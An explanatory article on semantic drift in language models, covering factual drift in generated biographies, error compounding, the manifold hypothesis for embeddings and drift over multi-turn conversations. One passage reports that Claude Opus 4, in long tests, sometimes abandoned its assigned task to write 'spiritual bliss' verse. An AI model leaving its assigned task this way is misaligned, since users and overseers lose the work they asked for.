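# Semantic drift in language models and why a model cannot easily tell where its training data ends

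## What semantic drift and the data manifold mean

Semantic drift happens when a language model's output gradually departs from the subject, facts, intent or word meanings it began with. A language model is a program that continues text, and its sentences can stay grammatical and plausible while their content changes. A related problem is that the model has no list of what the very large collection of text it was trained on covered, and it can write just as smoothly when it moves beyond that material.

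In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, translate an English news item into Thai and back a hundred times. In the original, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle on a bend and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. After two rounds, the story was nearly intact. By the tenth, a bus had been fined in dollars for dropping a large rock. By the fiftieth, the rock had hit the bus, the bus was receiving $50,000 in compensation, and an explosion had been added. By the hundredth, the bus had become a small car. Each version is a normal English sentence, and the last gives no hint of a driver or a fine. The researchers chose this example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how fast facts are typically lost. The same model lost facts much more slowly when it translated through French.

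### The basic terms

Most language models work by next-token prediction. A token is a word or a piece of one, and at each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. After "the lorry driver received a" it might give "fine" 0.4 and "call" 0.1 (invented figures). The system draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the model computes these probabilities. The network condenses the text so far into a list of numbers h, and each token has its own list w and a constant b. The token's score is the inner product of w and h, plus b. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the total of the exponentials, so that they add up to 1.

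Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the likelihood of a whole text:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

If "fine" has probability 0.4 and the full stop after it has probability 0.5, the pair has probability 0.2. Likelihood shrinks as a text gets longer, so researchers often compare the average log probability per token instead.

A training set is a finite collection of documents. Statisticians treat it as if a probability distribution had produced it, and this idealised distribution is called the training distribution. In a distribution that fits British news, "driver fined after crash" appears often and "crash fined after driver" almost never. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs with probability above zero, such as the numbers one to six for an ordinary die. This idea is of limited help for text because a finite collection of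 documents doesn't determine where the support ends. Softmax also gives some probability to every possible string of tokens, including gibberish, because an exponential is never zero.

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. Texts of similar meaning should have embeddings that lie close together, so "lorry" should be nearer to "truck" than to "slab". Cosine similarity compares two embeddings by the angle between them. For example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) point the same way and score 1, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at right angles and score 0. A simple way to measure drift is to compute the cosine similarity between the first version of a text and the latest one, but this can miss important changes, such as the butter in a recipe going from 200 g to 800 g, which alters only one character. For this reason, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When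 You Delegate*, wrote separate scoring programs for 52 kinds of document. They found that generic similarity measures accounted for at most 25% of the variation in their scores.

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution P is from another, Q:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

Suppose model P gives "fined" and "hurt" a probability of 0.5 each as the next word, and model Q gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence depends on the order in which the models are compared. With natural logarithms, the divergence of P from Q is about 0.51, and the divergence of Q from P is about 0.37. If Q gave zero probability to a word that P sometimes produces, the divergence of P from Q would be infinite.

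### What moves, and away from what

"Drift" has a definite meaning only once one knows what is moving and which fixed thing, the reference, it is moving away from.

*Know When To Stop* (Spataru, Hambro and colleagues, 2024) notes that "semantic drift" had been used in various senses and proposes a single definition for drift within a generated text. Under this definition, the text diverges from the subject set by the prompt andGradually loses coherence, relevance or truthfulness. Relevance is judged against the prompt and truthfulness against the world, so a biography can stay on its subject throughout and still be false from the third line on. The paper also introduces a score for how cleanly a text splits into a true first part and a false second part.

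Drift in a conversation is usually judged against a role or task assigned at the start. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes persona drift as a model's behaviour gradually diverging from that role. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report published with the model, gives an example. In automated tests that set specific tasks or roles, about 13% of interactions drifted within 50 turns into what Anthropic called "spiritual bliss", in which the model wrote verse about emptiness and gratitude instead of doing the task.

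Other researchers measure drift against a reference inside the network. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measures persona drift along a direction in the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing a reply. A lower reading along that direction means that the persona is further from the default assistant. This kind of drift can occur without drift from instructions. One of the three models, Gemma 2 27B, moved away from the assistant end during some writing tasks, probably because users had asked for particular creative voices, so it may have been doing what they wanted.

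When a model edits a document repeatedly, the original file is the reference for measuring drift. Laban and colleagues paired each editing instruction with its inverse, such as splitting a ledger by category and then merging it back, so that a perfect editor would return the starting document. After 20 such edits, the three strongest models they tested had corrupted about a quarter of the content on average. The lorry story is a similar case, because each round trip through Thai should have returned the original text.

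A model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves, stay fixed in all of these cases. Further training changes them and can shift the meanings of words. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) reports on a system that learned, from reward, to describe a picture to a listener. It sometimes came to use the word "tree" for the ground. The researchers measured this shift against a separate captioning model, trained on ordinary descriptions, by calculating how probable the system's descriptions were under that model.

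A provider can also replace or retrain a model without changing its name. A customer who sends the same prompt in March and in June may then get different answers. In this case, drift is measured against the model's behaviour in March.

The world can also change while the model stays the same. *Generative AI and Digital Ecosystem Resilience* (2026), a survey, calls this "concept drift" and lists it alongside semantic drift. Its example is face-recognition systems that suddenly had to cope with masks during the pandemic. Its formula defines concept drift as any change over time in P(X, y), the joint probability of an input X and its correct output y. This definition is broad because it covers two kinds of change that statisticians name separately.

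Covariate shift is a change in which inputs a model receives, while the right output for any given input stays the same. If a hospital uses a model trained to summarise newspaper articles to summarise discharge notes, the inputs change but the standard for a good summary of a given text stays the same. Concept shift is a change in the right output for the same input. For example, the correct answer to "Who is the British prime minister?" changed on 5 July 2024.

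Semantic drift within a text can happen without either kind of change in the world, and it can itself produce something like covariate shift. Each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next one. Deep into a long generation, the input is largely the model's own prose, including any mistakes, and may differ from the model's training data.

### The manifold hypothesis, and a test of it

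A manifold is a space that looks flat from close up, as the Earth's surface does to a person standing on it. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) gives the classical form of the manifold hypothesis, which is that high-dimensional observations concentrate near a smooth surface of much lower dimension. For example, a portrait with a million pixels is a point in a million-dimensional space, but a few factors (the angle of the head, the lighting, the expression) account for most of the difference between one portrait of a person and the next. The portraits therefore lie near a curved surface with few dimensions, and almost every point away from that surface is an image that looks like static.

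*Epistemology of Generative AI* (2026) applies this picture to language, describing meaningful utterances as a winding surface with far fewer dimensions than the 768-dimensional embedding space around it. If this is right, a text can move along the surface without leaving it. The hundredth version of the lorry story is ordinary English, so it would still lie on the surface, but a long way from where it started. Much semantic drift is probably of this kind, and a detector that only checks whether a text looks like normal language would miss it.

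For text, the phrase "data manifold" is partly figurative, because no token lies halfway between "lorry" and "bus" in the way that a head can turn by half a degree. Any smooth surface has to exist among the embeddings. A model has several kinds of embedding: a fixed list of numbers for each token at the input, lists in later layers that depend on the surrounding words, and sometimes a single list for a whole passage. Evidence about one kind does not necessarily apply to another. The central hypothesis of *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* is a strong version of the manifold claim, in which every layer has one smooth, connected manifold of far lower dimension than the space around it, and the token embeddings lie on the first.

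Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, tested the hypothesis on the input embeddings of the open models GPT-2, Llemma-7B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. They counted the other tokens within a distance r of a given token and measured how the count grew with r. On a flat sheet, doubling r quadruples the count, and in d dimensions the count grows as r to the power d. A plot of the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r should therefore be a straight line with slope d. In GPT-2, the slope around the token "#" is about 53. The researchers rejected the manifold hypothesis at a token if the slope changed by more than chance would explain, at a significance level of one in a thousand.

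They also tested a looser shape, a smooth fiber bundle, which one can imagine as a surface with some thickness. A small ball picks up the directions of the thickness as well as those of the surface, while a large ball registers mainly the surface. The slope may fall as the radius grows, but it may not rise. A significant rise leads to rejection. The preprint gives these counts:

| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Reject manifold | Reject fiber bundle, small radius | Reject fiber bundle, large radius |
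|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 | 7 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 | 2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 0 |

Roughly one token in a thousand fails the manifold test. Even these few failures matter, because a claim about the whole space has to hold at every token. The smallest p-value in each model (the chance of a deviation that large if the hypothesis were true) is below one in a million. Local dimension also varies widely within a single model, whereas a connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere. In GPT-2, at small radii, a quarter of tokens have an estimated dimension of 20 or less and another quarter have 531 or more.

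The researchers stress that a failure to reject is uninformative, so the tokens that passed the test are not evidence that the hypothesis holds. A rejection also does not identify what is wrong at a token. There may be a true singularity, such as a cusp or a pinch, or the surface may curve too sharply for the radius of the test. The researchers set that radius by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens, which involved some judgement.

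Many of the irregular tokens are word fragments or pieces that appear only at the start of words. Several of those that fail the fiber-bundle test have two roles, such as "monitor" and "affect", which can each be a noun or a verb. Some of the irregularity could come from language itself. Training must also matter, because Llemma and Mistral share the same set of tokens but have irregularities in different places.

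It is less certain whether any of this reaches the output. In work presented at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, Robinson and colleagues prove that for a generic transformer (the network design behind these models) the irregularities persist into the response under certain conditions. The response must be longer than 2wd/ℓ tokens but no longer than the context window. Here w is the length of the window, d is the dimension of a smooth space that contains the tokens, and ℓ is the length of an embedding. For Mistral-7B, with w and ℓ both 4,096 and d estimated at 48, 97 tokens would be enough. From this they predict that a prompt with an irregular token will get less stable answers than an equivalent prompt without one, but they left testing this to future work.

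The result rules out a single smooth surface at the input layer of four models, all from 2023 or earlier. It is compatible with the weaker idea that real text fills only a small part of the available space. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* accordingly assumes only that small neighbourhoods of meaning lie near a low-dimensional surface or a few such surfaces joined together. *A Type Theory of Sense* (2026) treats the whole space as stratified, meaning built from pieces of different dimension. It cites independent measurements which found that dimension also varies strongly in context-dependent embeddings. "Off the manifold" is therefore a reasonable shorthand for "unlike real text", but anyone measuring a distance from the manifold has to say which embeddings they mean and what shape they assume.

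### Three questions about a model's boundary

The same vagueness affects "out-of-distribution", the usual term for an input unlike those the training distribution produces. Participants in online AI safety forums have doubted that it means much for a model trained on most public text. One argued that a cat is plainly out-of-distribution for an image classifier that has only seen dogs, but that a language model has already seen every token a user can type, and that unseen strings are easy to make and often harmless. The writer invented a "fnurzle", a pink, noisy, corrugated glass object, and asked a model what would happen if someone let go of one in a living room. The model answered that it would probably shatter. The writer thought a word repeated 1,700 times might count as out-of-distribution, but was unsure whether ordinary language ever could.

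Another participant suggested that "out-of-distribution" should cover unusual inputs that may lead to unreasonable answers without anyone noticing, and gave extreme moral thought experiments as an example. But if bad answers are part of what makes an input out-of-distribution, then calling the input out-of-distribution cannot explain the bad answers. The definition needs a measure of similarity to the training data that does not depend on how well the model performs.

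Much of the confusion comes from treating three questions as one. Did the training data contain something like this input? Does anything measurable in the model, such as the likelihood it assigns, indicate whether the input is familiar? Will the model answer correctly? The knowledge boundary separates the questions a model answers correctly from those it does not, and it need not follow the edge of the training data.

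The fnurzle prompt was almost certainly absent from the training data, yet the model handled it sensibly. In contrast, LLaMa2-70B, a Meta model from 2023, made errors on a subject its training data must have covered well. Spataru and colleagues had it write a Wikipedia-style biography of Matthew Perry, the star of *Friends*. The text opens accurately with his best-known role, but then falsely says that he attended the University of Southern California and belonged to the Sigma Chi fraternity. The researchers traced where these details might have come from. Perry had intended to enrol at that university, the Wikipedia page on his father has the same wording about the fraternity, and a Phil Perry did belong to it. The false details seem to have come from the training data's good coverage of Perry.

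Familiarity is harder to identify as a signal inside the model. Spataru and colleagues tested two obvious candidates, the likelihood of a sentence and the spread of its token probabilities, on 4,516 sentences from such biographies, and found that neither correlated much with accuracy. They got better results by generating several more biographies of the same person and checking whether those contained a similar sentence, with a correlation of −0.41 between disagreement and accuracy.

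## Experiments on drift within a single text

In the Matthew Perry biography, the false details came after several accurate ones. Spataru and colleagues measured how typical that order is by labelling each fact in a text and looking at where it falls. The models they tested are now old, but later researchers have used the same method.

### The drift score

The method starts by splitting a text into atomic facts, which are short statements that each carry one piece of information. "Iggy Azalea (born 7 June 1990) is a rapper and singer" yields separate facts for her birth date, her rapping and her singing. Each fact gets a 1 if Wikipedia supports it and a 0 otherwise. True but irrelevant facts also get a 0, so a statement about Mariah Carey counts as an error in a biography of Azalea.

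One then tries every place where the list could be cut in two. For N facts, cut after the first k:

score at k = ½ × [(true facts among the first k) / k + (false facts among the rest) / (N − k)]

The drift score is the highest value over all the cuts, and the drift point is the cut that produces it. A text whose true facts all come before its false ones scores 1. The formula has an adjustable minimum for the number of facts on each side.

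In the sequence 1,1,1,0,1,0,0,0, a cut after the third fact leaves three true facts out of three on the left and four false facts out of five on the right. These proportions, 1 and 0.8, average 0.90. A cut after the fifth fact also gives 0.90, and every other cut that leaves at least one fact on each side gives less.

The sequence 1,0,1,0,1,0,1,0 has no drift in any ordinary sense. Yet a cut after the first fact scores 0.79, the average of the share of true facts on the left (1/1) and the share of false facts on the right (4/7). With a minimum of two facts per side, the best cut scores 0.63. Spataru and colleagues expected a text with no clear separation to score around 0.5. That is right for a typical cut, but the drift score uses the best one. With seven cuts to choose from, one will often look like drift by chance.

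A permutation test deals with this by shuffling the labels many times and counting how often a shuffled text scores at least as high as the real one. With eight facts, one can list every case. Four true and four false facts can appear in 70 orders, of which 50 score 0.79 or more and eight score 0.90 or more. A random order would therefore match or beat even the first sequence's score about 11% of the time. Eight facts are too few to distinguish drift from chance unless the order is perfect.

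### Five hundred biographies

LLaMa2-70B wrote biographies of 500 people, some famous and some obscure, with about 44 facts each. Their mean drift score was 0.78. Scores hardly varied between models, although accuracy did:

| Model | Facts supported | Mean drift score |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 24.6% | 0.77 |
| LLaMa2-7B | 34.8% | 0.76 |
| LLaMa2-13B | 39.4% | 0.77 |
| LLaMa2-70B | 44.6% | 0.78 |
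| GPT-3.5 | 46.0% | 0.79 |
| GPT-4 | 53.5% | 0.78 |

A mean drift score of 0.78 is weaker evidence of drift than it seems. Suppose a biography has 21 true facts and 26 false ones, and the split between the two sides must leave at least one fact on each. If the first fact is true, the biography's score is at least 0.78 regardless of the order of the other 46.

The permutation test is better evidence. Spataru and colleagues ran it on the roughly 40% of LLaMa2-70B's biographies that scored 0.75 or more, shuffling each one 1,000 times. They report the average probability of matching the real score by chance as below 0.02 in the main text, but below 0.02%, a hundred times smaller, in the appendix. Even the larger figure is hard to explain by chance, because if the order were random in every biography, the average probability for the top-scoring 40% would be about 0.2. The high scores also don't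 depend on one or two facts at the edge of a text, since 45% of biographies still scored above 0.75 when at least three facts were required on each side.

The test is weakened by shuffling facts individually. Facts from the same sentence tend to be true or false together, as with Perry's university and his fraternity there. Shuffling breaks up these clusters, so the shuffled texts mix true and false facts more than real prose would, even without drift. Shuffling whole sentences would have kept the clusters intact and made the test stricter.

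Drift usually began early. In 37% of the biographies, the drift point fell within the first tenth of the facts, and fewer than 7% had ten correct facts before the first false one. For obscure people, the scores fell into two groups, which the researchers suggest is because the model either got a few facts right and then drifted, or mixed true and false facts from the start. Some texts got stuck in a loop. A biography of Queen Suthida of Thailand correctly called her a former flight attendant, but then added that she was a former actress, model, beauty queen, Miss Thailand, Miss Universe and Miss World.

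### Stopping early, resampling and looking things up

If a text is mostly right up to some point and mostly wrong after it, ending it there should make it more accurate. When the researchers cut each biography at its true drift point, accuracy rose from 44.6% to 81.7%. The shortened texts had ten facts on average and kept only 41.8% of the correct facts. The rest came after the drift point, where about a third of statements were still true, so the shift from correct to incorrect in these texts is a tendency with many exceptions.

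Finding the true drift point requires the labels, so nobody can use it while a model is writing. One practical rule is to stop as soon as the end-of-text token is among the five most probable next tokens. This gave 58.0% accuracy with about 14 facts per biography. A better rule is to generate three more biographies of the same person and stop when a sentence disagrees with them much more than the opening sentence did. This rule, which relies on the link between disagreement and accuracy described earlier, gave 67.6% accuracy with about 13 facts. The model's own token probabilities would have been a poor signal for stopping, even when averaged over five samples.

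Resampling raised accuracy to 53.3% without shortening the texts much, leaving about 40 facts in each. The model wrote five candidates for each sentence, and the researchers kept the one that agreed best with the other biographies. This took at least ten times as much computation.

Letting LLaMa2-70B put questions to Atlas, a question-answering system that retrieves documents, helped little. With one question per biography, accuracy was 43.9%, slightly below the baseline. With unlimited questions it reached 54.4%, but the texts had 19 facts instead of 44, and 54 of the 500 had none at all. The model asked many needless questions, handled wrong answers from Atlas badly and sometimes began writing about the queries themselves. It had seen only one example of how to ask, so the result is a poor guide to current models, which developers train to use search tools.

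### Do errors compound?

An old explanation for this kind of decline is exposure bias, a mismatch between how models are trained and how they are used. In training, a model predicts each token from text that people wrote, but in use it has to build on its own output. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) describes the supposed consequence: after one error, the model predicts every later token from faulty text, and its probabilities move away from what they should be.

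According to a well-known argument, models that write one token at a time can't be reliable over long texts. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) attributes the argument to a 2023 post by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. If each token has a probability e of being wrong, and errors are independent, the chance that all n tokens are right is (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, this is 37% after 100 tokens and about one in 23,000 after 1,000.

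The formula is correct if its assumptions hold. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives it for a chain of reasoning steps, under the explicit assumptions that steps fail independently and that the answer is right only if every step is. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* also assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error. These assumptions suit a long multiplication done without checking but not prose, because a biography with one wrong date is still mostly right and a later sentence can correct an earlier one.

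Arbuzov and colleagues add that tokens differ in how much depends on them. They cite a study which found that only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. In their alternative formula, k key tokens have a high error rate and the remaining tokens have a much lower one:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Suppose a 1,000-token text has 20 key tokens with an error rate of 1% each, and the rest are safe. The chance of a correct text is then 82%. These numbers are invented because nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark. The formula shows only that slow decay is possible.

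Both formulas give the chance that a whole text contains no errors. That chance falls with length even if accuracy never changes, so neither formula explains drift. If errors were independent and equally likely everywhere, the fiftieth fact would be true as often as the first. For accuracy to fall with position, either earlier errors must make later ones more likely or the later facts must be harder to get right.

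Two early studies of the first possibility, both published before ChatGPT's release, reached different conclusions. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) found that the mismatch between training and use reduced quality somewhat, but that the reduction didn't grow as the preceding text got longer. The models tended to recover from a bad start. In *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022), Arora, El Asri and colleagues concluded that errors accumulate and spoil the text, and that perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, doesn't reflect this.

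*Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) explains differently how errors might spread. The models it tested often got the last digit of an answer wrong when they wrote out the whole number, but did better when the researchers supplied the correct earlier digits. Faulty working may not be the only reason for these errors. Other research has found that a model's internal state can reveal when the preceding text is wrong, and the model may then continue as though the task were to write a wrong answer.

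### Running out of facts

Drift could also arise without earlier errors causing later ones. A model might begin with what it has learned best about a person and, if it has to keep writing, move on to details it has learned poorly or not at all.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested this against the alternatives on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. They asked for biographies of 183 people at lengths from 100 to 500 words. The share of supported facts fell from 94.5% in the shortest texts to 90.5% in the longest. For 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. The decline persists in this far more accurate model, but it is small.

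To see whether errors spread, the researchers changed facts in the opening sentence and had GPT-4o continue the text. For example, they changed Harrison Ford's birth date from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943. The accuracy of the next sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%, and the text after the opening was slightly more accurate overall than in the unaltered versions. In ordinary biographies, a fact was slightly more likely to be false if the one before it was false (a correlation of about 0.1), but there was no clear link to later facts. The altered openings were a mild test, though, because little in the rest of a biography depends on the exact birth date. A wrong profession might have caused more errors.

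The length of the preceding text made no difference either. GPT-4o wrote a section on a person's early life, then a 200-word section on their career. When the first section grew from 100 to about 400 words, the accuracy of the second section stayed within a quarter of a percentage point of 92.5%.

The amount the model had to write on one subject did affect accuracy. Zhao and colleagues compared 400 words on a single part of someone's life with 200 words on each of two parts, and balanced the prompts so that both conditions covered the same topics equally. For early life and career, accuracy was 86.0% with one topic at a time and 88.3% with two. For early life and personal life, it was 82.5% and 85.4%. They concluded that running out of reliable facts is the main cause of the decline in accuracy.

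This is the best available explanation for biographies, although it rests on one model and on gaps of two to three points. It also fits the early drift in LLaMa2-70B, which had less reliable knowledge. One of the paper's examples fits less well. In a 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, GPT-4o wrote that he headed the Andhra Pradesh High Court from February 2010. In the 200-word version, it wrongly moved his appointment to 2009. The model had already produced a better date, so running out of reliable knowledge can't fully explain the error.

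Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, give more reason to think that missing knowledge only partly explains drift. They put five questions about one topic into a single prompt and also asked each question separately. Across 16 small models, accuracy in the combined answers fell from 51.3% on the first question to 30.1% on the fifth. Nearly all the models did better when asked the same questions separately, so they sometimes failed to use facts they could produce in another setting.

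The size of the fall is harder to interpret. Another model wrote the questions from Wikipedia articles and may have put the best-known facts first. Accuracy also dropped from 45% to 24% after three wrong answers in a row. That could mean errors lead to more errors, but the model would also give runs of wrong answers on a topic it had learned little about.

### Tasks in which facts can't run out

The newest large test, in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026), used tasks that require almost no stored knowledge, such as multiplying matrices. Each task has a single correct long answer that a program can check. The more than 50 models tested, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, were more accurate early in their answers than late, so the pattern extends to much newer models than LLaMa2, at least for tasks of this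 kind.

One task was to replace each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner, A with T and C with G. The prompt gives the rule and the sequence, so the model cannot run out of the information it needs. Amit and colleagues used this task to test whether earlier errors cause later ones. They took a model's partial answer, made some correct letters wrong or some wrong letters correct, and had the model produce a later letter again. Earlier errors made later errors more likely, and adding errors lowered accuracy more than removing them raised it. The overall share of correct letters mattered about twice as much as the share among the last ten. Length also lowered accuracy separately, with 95% of that drop occurring within about 67 letters.

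This result is compatible with the GPT-4o result because the two tasks make different demands. To copy a long sequence, a model has to keep its place, and its own output is one of the few clues to where that is. The models averaged only 37.8% on this task, while random letters would score about 25%. Because the scoring compares letters position by position, one skipped letter can make most of the following ones count as wrong. Many models probably lost their place, and errors in the earlier text may have made it harder to find again. A model writing a biography doesn't have to keep its place in a sequence. Conditioning on its own errors can therefore make a model drift a lot in one kind of text and only a little in another.

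Summaries fall in between, because the facts are all in the source document but the model has to keep drawing on it. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (Yang, Yoon et al., 2025) scored each part of a summary from 0 to 1 by how well the source supports it. Llama-3.1-8B's long summaries of 8,000-token Wikipedia texts scored 0.76 in the first fifth and 0.61 in the last. Scores for Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o mini also declined. Mistral-7B's scores did not decline consistently, and with 3,000-token texts its opening scored lowest. Scores for human-written summaries dipped in the middle and recovered, so the fall at the end does not come from how summaries are normally structured.

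Yang and colleagues compared the two models' attention, the weights a network places on earlier tokens as it computes the next one. By the last sentence of a summary, Llama placed far more weight on text it had already generated, while Mistral's weight on its own text stayed about level. This suggests that Llama's summaries drifted because the model relied increasingly on its own words instead of the source, but the evidence is a correlation from only two models. Summarising the document in pieces and then merging the results raised the score for the last fifth of Llama's summaries from 0.64 to 0.75.

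Removing a model's earlier mistakes from its context can also help. In the step-by-step tasks of *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate for longer when the researchers kept only its most recent turns. Prompting models to check their own work did not fully solve the problem. Dropping old turns only suits tasks that no longer need them, so it would not work for a summary or a story. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that the same research also found larger models to be just as prone to building on their own errors, and that the effect disappears when a model reasons at length before answering (often called thinking mode).

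Thinking mode helps less consistently with factual claims. *HalluHard* (2026) measured how many of the false references in a model's first reply reappeared later in the same conversation. GPT-5.2 repeated 20.5% of them without thinking mode and 12.5% with it. GPT-5's rate rose with thinking mode, from 5.4% to 9.4%, but those rates reflect only 16 and 21 repeated references.

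## Experiments on drift over a conversation

In a conversation, a model builds on the user's messages as well as its own text, and the user's messages can pull it away from its task or bring it back. Some researchers find that drift soon levels off, while others find that conversations wander or that performance drops sharply. Their findings differ partly because they don't all compare the model with the same thing.

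### Drift as distance from another model

The main evidence that drift levels off comes from Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?* They compared several test models with a reference model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1. At each turn, both models receive the conversation so far and assign probabilities to the next tokens. Drift at turn t is the KL divergence between the test model's probabilities, qₜ, and the reference model's, pₜ:

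Dₜ = KL(qₜ ‖ pₜ)

One might expect this number to keep climbing as the model loses track of the original request and builds on its own mistakes. Dongre and colleagues propose a different pattern:

Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

Here g is the systematic part of the change, η is random noise of limited size, and δ is the effect of a correction, such as a reminder of the goal. If g is positive when divergence is low and negative when divergence is high, g pulls divergence back towards an equilibrium in between.

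To estimate the equilibrium, the researchers fitted a straight line to the changes between turns:

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + b × Dₜ

The expected change is zero when Dₜ equals −a/b. If a is 10 and b is −0.5, this equilibrium is 20. A divergence of 28 would change by 10 − 14 = −4, to 24, then fall to 22 and 21. A divergence of 12 would rise to 16, then 18, then 19.

The researchers tested three open models: Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B and LLaMA-3.1-70B, and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B. In a rewriting task, the model had to keep summarising a passage in exactly three bullet points, in a formal academic tone and within 100 to 200 words. Over eight turns, the user made requests that conflicted with these rules, first asking for a slightly more conversational tone, then for a personal anecdote. Some runs included reminders of the rules at turns 3 and 6.

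The other task used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations about shopping and flights. The test model played the customer, with a goal such as exchanging a keyboard. Some runs included reminders of that goal at turns 4 and 7.

Divergence fluctuated in both tasks but didn't climb steadily. In the rewriting task, LLaMA-3.1-8B's estimated equilibrium fell from 20.4 without reminders to 17.6 with them. In the customer task, reminders lowered average divergence by 6% to 12%. OpenAI's o1, used as a judge, also rated the replies with reminders as better aligned with the customer's goal and character. LLaMA-3.1-70B's rating rose from 2.7 to 3.4 out of 5.

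### What the fitted line can show

Random noise also produces the negative slope b that Dongre and colleagues treat as the sign of a restoring force. Suppose a coin toss at each turn sets divergence to either 12 or 18. The next value is always 15 on average, so divergence falls by an average of 3 after an 18 and rises by an average of 3 after a 12. The fitted line has a slope of −1 and an equilibrium of 15, although nothing pulls the values back. In a long series, the line would also account for half the variation in the changes (an R² of 0.5).

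The paper's estimates for the rewriting task are as follows:

| Model | Reminders | Slope b | Equilibrium −a/b | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | −0.957 | 1.8 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | −1.250 | 0.6 | 0.63 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | No | −1.049 | 14.8 | 0.49 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | Yes | −1.007 | 15.7 | 0.28 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | No | −1.432 | 20.4 | 0.72 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Yes | −2.444 | 17.6 | 0.54 |

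Without reminders, the results for GPT-4.1 and LLaMA-3.1-70B are almost exactly what independent noise around a constant would give. Each line is also fitted to only seven changes, from eight turns. With so few points, even a random walk, which has no restoring force, usually yields a negative slope.

The fall from 20.4 to 17.6 is also hard to interpret because, taken literally, the fitted equation for LLaMA-3.1-8B with reminders describes growing swings around 17.6 and never settles there. Divergence settles only if the slope is between −2 and 0. At −2.444, each deviation from the equilibrium leads to one 1.444 times as large in the opposite direction. Divergence one unit above 17.6 would be 1.4 below it at the next turn, then 2.1 above and then 3.0 below. For LLaMA-3.1-70B, the estimated equilibrium rose with reminders.

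The theory has a similar gap. Dongre and colleagues give a limit on how far divergence can be from its equilibrium D*:

|Dₜ − D*| ≤ λᵗ |D₀ − D*| + (ε − δ̄) / (1 − λ)

Here λ is between 0 and 1, ε is the largest possible noise and δ̄ is the average strength of the reminders. The first term shrinks towards zero as the conversation continues. If the reminders are stronger than the noise, the second term is negative, so the limit eventually becomes negative, which is impossible for a distance. The formula doesn't capture that a steady push from reminders would move the equilibrium. The researchers present the formula as an illustration and don't claim it holds for all models.

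The size of the divergence is hard to interpret as well. GPT-4.1's divergence from itself should be zero, but the paper gives it as below 0.05 in the text, about 0.7 in a plot and 1.8 in the table of fitted values. LLaMA and GPT-4.1 also split text into tokens differently, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers matched them, so some of the gap of 15 to 20 may come from that mismatch. Even a perfectly measured gap would show only that the two models differ. It would be evidence of drift only if it changed over the conversation, and in the customer task it stayed within a narrow band throughout.

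In the experiments, divergence from GPT-4.1 did not grow uncontrollably within about ten turns, and the judge's ratings suggest that reminders help. However, a slow rise over a hundred turns would be very hard to detect in runs this short.

### Conversations that move away from their start

When two language models talk only to each other, the conversation can drift far from its opening topic. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) had two base models take turns for 25 rounds. Base models are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. One conversation opened with a remark about train stations at night, moved on to coffee shops, and ended as a list of places the speaker likes to go, including the local grocery store, pharmacy and post office.

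Of the 50 conversations, 35 fell into repetition. In some of the other 15, the subject changed completely, sometimes jumping to computer code. The set-up made this likely, because each model's input was only the other's latest output, at most 50 tokens long, and no longer included the opening sentence after the first exchange. An assistant with the whole conversation in its input should keep to a subject better. The models, Mistral Nemo Base and Llama 2 13B, were also fairly old.

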